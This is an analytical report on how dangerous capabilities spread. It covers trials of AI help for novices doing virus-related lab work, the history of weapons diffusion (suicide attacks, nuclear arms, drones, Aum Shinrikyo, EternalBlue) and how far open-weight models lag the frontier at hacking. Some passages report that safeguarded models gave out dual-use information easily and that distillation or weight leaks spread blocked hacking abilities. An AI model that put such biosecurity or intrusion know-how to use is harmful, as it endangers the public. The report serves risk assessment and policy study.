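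Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

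The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Very few people in either group managed it.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
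| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher among those with the models. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, and they chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

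Because completion was so rare, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 percent of people to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 percent. The result is good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

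Participants found the models less useful as the weeks passed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

AI helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, which suggests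 that many participants didn't know how to use them well or when to trust them. Most of the models had their usual safeguards, but 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from these two studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But the studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers to separate problems, while Hong and colleagues counted people as successful only if they finished several long tasks, so small gains at each stage can be hard to see in a final count of nine people.

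### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from the laboratory trial. They found that bad advice had held participants back, as well as the lack of tacit knowledge that had seemed to be the main obstacle. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original records counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to complete the task. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both a correct combination and a suitable method.

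If those 29 are the right comparison, 41 percent of the people with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who planned well may also have had more careful lab technique. Although 17 of the 29 still failed, better models could remove part of the obstacle without improving anyone's technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly worded questions.

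Some biosecurity researchers think people overestimate the hands-on obstacle too. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in full | Weeks to months |
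| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that high-school students learn laboratory work for competitions.

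The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Combining several skills was much harder, and only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. But participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, and weren't allowed to study the tasks in between. Someone who practised full-time for a year would have more than ten times as long. The low completion rate is therefore compatible with an effective-use lag of months for a committed person, at least for these tasks. A real project would take longer, because the trial supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the work and never required participants to join the steps into one continuous process.

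Government tests also suggest that novices can do more than many people expected. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in the biology tests, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. The first result concerns planning, where Zhang and colleagues also found a large benefit. The second is harder to interpret without knowing how similar people would have done without AI, since five people in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core tasks using only the internet.

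Even a large improvement in novices' laboratory skills might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future version of the trial, in which AI increased novices' success fivefold, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is the opinion of a group that had overestimated novices' success in the original trial, but it is consistent with laboratory skill being only one of several things an attacker needs.

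### From advice to doing the work

All of these trials tested people who asked a model for help and then did the work themselves. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, could make some of the user's skills unnecessary. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) tested seven models on biology software that normally requires expertise. Many scored around 80 percent when asked which program performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Agents could operate the two programs in the study, though most did so unreliably, often because they mishandled data. Closed-weight models also frequently refused or had their answers blocked. Giving some agents extra biological detail didn't consistently improve their results, so an expert might not get much more out of them than a novice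 would.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 to test whether agents can interpret the raw results of real experiments, which are often messier than exam questions, with failures, unclear images and conflicting observations. An agent that did this well could help a novice recognise common failures, the third skill in Jia and colleagues' table, but the novice would still have to repeat the experiment by hand.

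Robots could eventually take over the manual work as well. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes an AI agent that operates ordinary, unmodified laboratory instruments. It writes its own control programs, revises them after trying them on a real bench, and saves them for later use. A skill learned this way is no longer tacit, because it exists as code that others could copy. A novice using such a system would need less manual skill but more equipment, and someone would have to sell it to them.

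## How did earlier weapons and attack tools spread?

Studies of consumers are little help in understanding obstacles such as money and organisation, because almost anyone can afford internet banking and use it without organisational change. Researchers who study weapons have paid much more attention to both obstacles, and they can check old forecasts against what happened. Nuclear weapons reached far fewer states than President Kennedy feared in 1963, whereas a leaked piece of American hacking software was causing damage around the world within a month of the leak.

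### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to take up a new way of fighting, an armed force needs the money to buy or build the equipment and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. This is known as adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz calls the money an innovation requires its financial intensity, which depends largely on the cost of each unit. His term for the ability to change is organisational capital, which is harder to measure and tends to be scarce where officers have built their careers on the old methods.

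Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and carriers decided major battles in the Pacific in 1942, yet only a handful of navies have ever run large ones. The USS Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion without its aircraft and escorts. A navy also has to train pilots to land on a moving deck and crews to handle dozens of aircraft in a small space. Early adopters had to persuade admirals who had built their careers on battleships to make battleships less central. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull in 1998 but didn't commission the ship until 2012, and its pilots only began landing on it that year. Most other states never tried to build a carrier force. They bought submarines and missiles that threaten carriers, or relied on an ally that had carriers.

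Cost and reorganisation favour different adopters. High costs favour rich states, but rich states often stumble over innovations that are complicated to organise, since they have the most invested in existing methods. Combining the two gives four predictions:

| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap per unit** | Spreads widely (dynamite, assault rifles) | Spreads to new or flexible groups (suicide attacks) |
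| **Expensive per unit** | Spreads to rich states that want it (nuclear weapons) | Spreads to very few (aircraft carriers) |

Horowitz studied three of these four cases. The fourth, the cheap and simple one, comes from historian Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People*, which follows how terrorists and insurgents have used new technology. According to a review in War on the Rocks, factories in the Warsaw Pact states, Egypt and China made so many assault rifles that tens of thousands reached legal and illegal arms markets.

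### Suicide attacks

Suicide attacks are a useful test of the theory because money is hardly a barrier to adopting them. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) cites an estimate of about $150 for the equipment. The organisational demands are much greater, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, keep them committed, and accept the steady loss of members. Groups that had spent years teaching recruits to escape and withstand interrogation had to train suicide attackers quite differently.

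Horowitz took a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 and studied the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He expected older groups to be less likely to adopt the tactic because they would have more settled routines and more people able to block a change. In his simplest model, a group ten years older than another had roughly half the odds of adoption (the chance that a group adopted divided by the chance that it didn't). After he allowed for groups' motives, locations and links to Al Qaeda, the older group's odds were still nearly 40 percent lower.

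The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA fit this pattern. All three were experienced, but only the PLO's main faction, Fatah, ever adopted suicide terrorism, almost twenty years after it first appeared. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares these groups to successful companies that cannot break old habits.

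The statistical result is weaker than it looks, because Horowitz didn't measure how old groups were when they made the decision. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. His estimates for religiously motivated groups therefore compare groups founded at different times, and don't follow any group as it ages:

| "Age" in the study | Year the group was founded | Estimated chance that a religious group adopted |
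|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2001–2005 | 50–60% |
| 15 | 1991 | 27% |
| 22 | 1984 | 15% |
| 51 | 1955 | Under 1% |

For groups without a religious motive, the estimate never rose above 7.5 percent and age had no significant effect.

Two other political scientists, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, raised this problem in an exchange with Horowitz. A group founded in 1983 that lasted a year counts as 23 years old, although it had no time to become set in its ways. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) also point out that 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have formed in order to use this tactic, in which case their flexibility explains little. Horowitz replied that his main prediction was always about whether a group was founded before or after the tactic appeared in the early 1980s. But a group that dissolved in 1987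 had also seen far fewer examples to copy than one still active in 2003.

Another objection is that some groups may not have wanted the tactic. Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups had reason to consider it because all were fighting for survival. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), argue that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemy is too well protected for ordinary methods. They measured protection by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army. Groups facing more heavily equipped armies were more likely to adopt the tactic, and once the analysis included this factor, Horowitz's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that bombers usually strike fixed targets such as police stations, not tanks. The measure is crude, but it is enough to show that a group's failure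 to adopt the tactic is poor evidence that it was unable to do so.

The evidence is stronger that know-how passed through personal contact. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. Al Qaeda already had money, weapons and willing members, but before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, its leader, Osama bin Laden, sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, even though the two groups belonged to rival branches of Islam. In Horowitz's full model, groups with strong links to Al Qaeda had about six times the odds of adopting suicide attacks, although groups that already wanted to use the tactic may have sought out those links. Religion wasn't essential. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all Middle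 Eastern groups together.

### Kennedy's forecast

By 1963 four states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

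We can check the forecast against the dates in Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation*. The count below includes Israel, which has never admitted having nuclear weapons, though most experts believe it has had them since the 1960s. The 2026 figure comes from SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
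| 2026 | None | 9 |

More states have considered nuclear weapons than have built them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* counts 31 states that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme and 10 that obtained weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, so nine states have nuclear weapons today.

Kennedy gave his figures as a warning of what would happen if his policy failed, so the low count doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one of his main reasons for seeking a test ban. Five months after the news conference, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. But the treaty allowed underground tests,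 and neither China nor France signed it. China tested its first bomb the following year. Burr and Montford add that some of Kennedy's advisers thought the treaty "worth a try" but doubted that it could stop new nuclear powers from emerging.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states with no interest in the bomb had the least reason not to join. Of 13 statistical studies of the treaty listed by CSIS, a Washington research institute, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and South Korea, and pressed them not to build their own nuclear weapons. Much of the restraint may be due to such arrangements,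 which have no obvious equivalent for criminal gangs.

### Why did so few states build the bomb?

Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower and less successful, although the basic physics is far better known than it was in 1945. The political scientist Jacques Hymans reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that all seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched projects later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. In contrast, the time ordinary technologies take to spread to new countries has shrunk.

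Hymans blames bad management. He argues that the later projects often belonged to authoritarian governments whose leaders interfered with their scientists, rewarded loyalty over competence and set unrealistic deadlines. If he is right, the bomb requires more organisational skill than Horowitz's classification implies. But the later projects also faced export controls, inspections and sanctions that the earlier ones had largely escaped, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The states with the strongest industries had also mostly started earlier. Ten later projects are too few to separate these causes.

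Researchers have used statistical studies to test whether capability or motive matters more. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) estimated the chance that a state would move to the next of three stages towards a weapon, given that it hadn't already done so, which is the same kind of chance as the left side of the Bass equation. Richer states were more likely to advance, which points to capability. States were also more likely to advance if they faced outside threats, lacked a great power's protection or traded little with the rest of the world, which are mostly matters of motive. Jo and Gartzke (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Security concerns and technical capability helped explain which states started programmes, while security concerns, economic strength and domestic politics helped explain which ones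 acquired weapons.

These results are fragile. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, re-examined the factors that such studies had identified and concluded that most do not strongly explain which states sought nuclear weapons, and that even fewer improve predictions. Researchers have proposed more explanations than there are nuclear states, so a few unusual cases can change the results.

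Individual cases also show that motive matters. Japan and Germany have had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons for decades and haven't done so, while North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, has. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that nuclear power stations give a state more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions. The number of actors able to use a dangerous capability can therefore be far higher than the number who will use it.

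### Armed drones

The first studies of armed drones also found that both need and ability mattered. *Droning On* (2017), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz, compared countries statistically and found that those that had territorial disputes or faced terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Technical capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most advanced ones. Democracies and dictatorships both had reasons to want armed models.

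In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argued that advanced drones would spread slowly because an aircraft like the American Reaper depends on a large system of satellite links, ground stations, bases, trained crews and analysts who can find targets in hours of video. Even Britain, France and Germany had struggled to develop or adopt such systems. Gilli and Gilli cite this paper to show that they dismiss only Horowitz's evidence that organisational obstacles limited suicide attacks, not organisational obstacles in general.

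Drone warfare has since spread beyond a few advanced states, contrary to the broader expectation. One reason is that countries could buy drones instead of developing them. Turkey and China exported armed drones that were cheaper and less capable than the Reaper, and Azerbaijan used Turkish ones to great effect against Armenian forces in 2020. Another reason is that people found much cheaper ways to do some of the same jobs. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped grenades from small drones sold to hobbyists. Russia and Ukraine now use small attack drones in enormous numbers. Many cost several hundred dollars each, so the price of one Reaper, roughly $30 million, would buy tens of thousands.

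A small drone still can't circle a distant target for a day, and few states can do everything the United States does with a Reaper. Gilli and Gilli may therefore have been right about advanced drones, but their forecast was a poor guide to when armies and insurgents would attack each other from the air. Similarly, an analyst might correctly predict that few gangs will be able to run the best AI model, but miss a cheaper one that is good enough to break into a hospital's network.

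Armies also need organisation to use cheap drones. Both armies in Ukraine have had to train pilots, set up repair workshops and keep changing their equipment as the other side learns to jam it. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Horowitz's theory allows for this, because a fall in cost doesn't remove the organisational obstacle. But the war also gave both countries an urgent reason to overcome it.

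### Aum Shinrikyo and biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had most of what a group needs to adopt a new weapon under adoption-capacity theory. It had plenty of money, no long military tradition to defend, and thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died in those attempts. The cult had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sarin attacks still killed far fewer people than the cult's leaders wanted.

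The cult Aum Shinrikyo adopted biological weapons quite quickly but never managed to use them effectively. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They found that the leaders tended to choose people for devotion over expertise, and that chemical weapons were easier for the cult to develop than biological ones. The cult's secrecy also kept it from getting outside help with mistakes.

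In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes. She argues that the hardest knowledge to acquire is tacit, and that much of it is spread across a team whose members each know only part of the work. Buying equipment or stealing documents doesn't transfer it. When the Soviet Union moved production of one agent to a new plant, the staff had written procedures from an existing plant but still needed years of work and help from that plant's specialists. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't easily learn from each other.

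This evidence comes from a small number of programmes, most of which ended before 2000. Large secret organisations may also have problems that a small team of friends would avoid. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, show what a skilled person might do alone. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who would already have had the training, the material and a place to work. The case is consistent with Ouagrham-Gormley, but it means that people with years of relevant practice are a different risk from a cult starting from nothing. The dispute over whether AI can replace some of that practice therefore matters most for groups like Aum. The novice laboratory trials have only begun to test whether it can.

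### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a US National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An intruder could use it to take control of a machine over a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for about five years when an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after being warned.

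| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows | −31 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 28 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 74 |

WannaCry spread by itself from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. NotPetya looked similar but destroyed data permanently. Its creators aimed it at Ukraine, but it also crippled companies elsewhere, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

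A weapon that has to be manufactured could not have spread this fast. Developing the exploit took rare skill, but anyone could copy it, and each copy worked as well as the original. Once it was public, neither the Shadow Brokers nor the NSA could take it back. It cost each user almost nothing and fitted easily into what hackers were already doing, so it belongs with dynamite and rifles in the table of four predictions. Criminals were using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers before WannaCry appeared.

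Secrecy was also a weaker barrier than it seemed. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, over a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after seeing them used in an attack. Unlike a bomb, which destroys most of the evidence of how it was made, software used in an attack may leave a careful opponent with a copy.

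The exploit was an excellent way to break into computers, but having it didn't guarantee success. The WannaCry attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, collected only about $140,000 in the first few months, less than a dollar for each infected machine. They had no reliable way of telling which victims had paid, so victims who paid often didn't get their files back. They had also left in a feature that let a British researcher halt most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked.

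NotPetya was far more effective. The same governments blamed it on Russian military intelligence, which had combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords and delivered the attack through updates to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. Its operators also wanted to do damage, so they didn't need to collect money. States were therefore behind the two most destructive uses of the leaked exploit, even though anyone could download it for free. This is some evidence that skill and organisation still matter when the tool is free, although two attacks are too few to tell how much.

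Microsoft's fix was as easy to copy as the exploit, but almost every organisation had to install it to prevent widespread damage from even one competent group of attackers. Many hadn't installed it two months after its release, some because they feared that an update would break old equipment and others because they ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. In 2018, more than a year after the fix, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

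### Software alone, or software with materials and hands

A dangerous AI capability that works entirely through computers, such as autonomous network intrusion, resembles EternalBlue after its leak once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Before publication, the closest comparison is with the years when the NSA kept the exploit to itself. Theft, a leak or a rival's own discovery can end that period suddenly. The slow spread of nuclear weapons among states would be a misleading comparison, because the number of holders can go from one to thousands in a day after a leak.

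Unlike EternalBlue, which could run on an ordinary laptop, a large model needs expensive computing power for as long as it is in use. This should slow down amateurs more than gangs that can rent machines or use stolen accounts. But a model that can find flaws is harder to defend against, because after a company patches one flaw, as Microsoft did with the one EternalBlue depended on, attackers can use the model to look for others.

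Suicide attacks and WannaCry are the better comparisons for software-only crimes that need an organisation behind them. In both cases the tool is cheap, but recruiting people, changing routines or getting paid is difficult. Established extortion gangs already have much of the organisation they need, so they should be able to use a new intrusion tool sooner than newcomers can. Horowitz's theory might instead suggest that young groups would overtake them. That depends on whether AI improves the gangs' existing methods or makes them obsolete. Given the dispute over suicide attacks, there is little reason to trust a forecast based on a group's age.

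Aum Shinrikyo is the closest precedent for capabilities that also need materials and hands-on work, such as biological weapons. Even if a model gives good advice to everyone who asks on the same day, these capabilities should spread slowly and unevenly, with many would-be attackers stuck between a first attempt and effective use. The nuclear record supports this only in part. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely because the weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare, hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. Biological weapons have few such bottlenecks, since hospitals, universities and breweries use much of the same equipment.

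Drones spread more slowly than EternalBlue but much faster than nuclear weapons. They combine software that anyone can copy with parts that anyone can buy. A biological capability would spread more like drones if laboratory robots became cheap and common.

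## How soon does a frontier capability become available to many actors?

Only a few actors had EternalBlue before it leaked, but that day it became available to anyone with an internet connection. AI capabilities usually spread less suddenly, because another developer first has to build a model that matches the original and then publish its weights. Since 2024 this has taken two to ten months, depending on which skills researchers test and how they measure the delay. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months, and hacking skills have tended to arrive later than general ability.

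### Falling costs and growing budgets

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls quickly. In 2017, training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better training methods halved the computation needed to reach that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these rates would cut the cost by about 72 percent a year, from $1,000 to about $6 in four years, which is close to the actual fall.

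Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars in hardware, which buys a budget of b calculations: b = f_h(i). The training method then turns those calculations into performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word: p = f_a(b). Putting one inside the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Each actor can also get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The largest spender benefits from the same improvements and starts with the most money, so it tends to reach new capabilities first.

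GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. To illustrate both effects, suppose that costs keep falling tenfold every two years, the first model with a certain capability costs $1 billion to train, and its developer doubles its budget every year.

| Years since the first model | Cost of training a model with the capability | Who can afford it | Leading developer's budget | What that budget buys, at year-0 prices |
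|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The leading developer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | Other large technology companies | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | Start-ups with good funding | $16 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | $1 million | A rich criminal group | $64 billion | $64 trillion |

The criminal group can eventually train the capability itself, but by then the leading developer has far more advanced ones. Actual budgets have also grown fast. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest models has doubled every six months since 2010. Cheaper hardware would explain only part of that growth, so spending on those models must have nearly tripled each year.

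The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Once a model can complete an attack every time, a better model adds nothing to that attack, and followers can catch up. The access effect is therefore the one that matters for how many attackers can use a fixed capability.

Followers have caught up much faster than falling costs alone would allow. At the rate in the example, a company that spent a tenth as much as the leader would be two years behind, and one only four months behind would have to spend about two-thirds as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch's general index, with 148 points against 150. At the example's rate, falling costs alone would have taken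 about two years to make up for that difference in computation.

Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and training methods may recently have improved faster than the example assumes. But the gap in resources between countries is also large. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Developers in China produce most of the leading open-weight models, and they have probably had other help in catching up.

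### How a capability leaves its first holder

Sometimes a rival develops the same capability independently. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 was also closed, so a second company had the capability, but the public couldn't download the model.

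When a developer publishes its methods, followers don't have to rediscover them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "thinking" model, and published a paper on its training methods. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* analyses how R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Companies can slow this spread by keeping their methods secret, which Pilz and colleagues expect to widen the leaders' advantage.

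Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A follower needs only enough access to ask the stronger model many questions, but it can't copy answers it doesn't receive. The Decoder suggests this is one reason Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did well on ordinary tests but poorly at advanced hacking. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking three months later, so if the explanation is right, blocking the answers didn't hold the company back for long.

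A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability without training anything. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights appeared online about a week later. An intelligence service could instead keep stolen weights secret and use the model for years, and measurements of open-weight models would not reveal it. Similarly, a Chinese group apparently used NSA hacking tools before the Shadow Brokers leaked them.

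The measurements below all concern open release, which gives the capability to the most people at once.

The lag varied widely in older cases. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers a model that it called comparable, OPT-175B, almost two years later. The image generator DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, and people could download a rival, Stable Diffusion, by August. Few companies were trying to train large models then, so these cases are a poor guide to current lags.

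### How far behind are open-weight models in general?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. That difference doesn't establish that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

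For each day in those five months, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The time between that date and the day being measured is the lag. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the closed model as not clearly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

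This rule is generous. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi can count as having caught up with Gemini despite its lower score. When the researchers required a higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score:

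| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags don't shrink steadily over time. Ergo came out a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro but was almost four months further behind, so the lag depends heavily on which model one picks.

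### How far behind are they at hacking?

General scores can hide weaknesses in a particular skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared models on hacking alone. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

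One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

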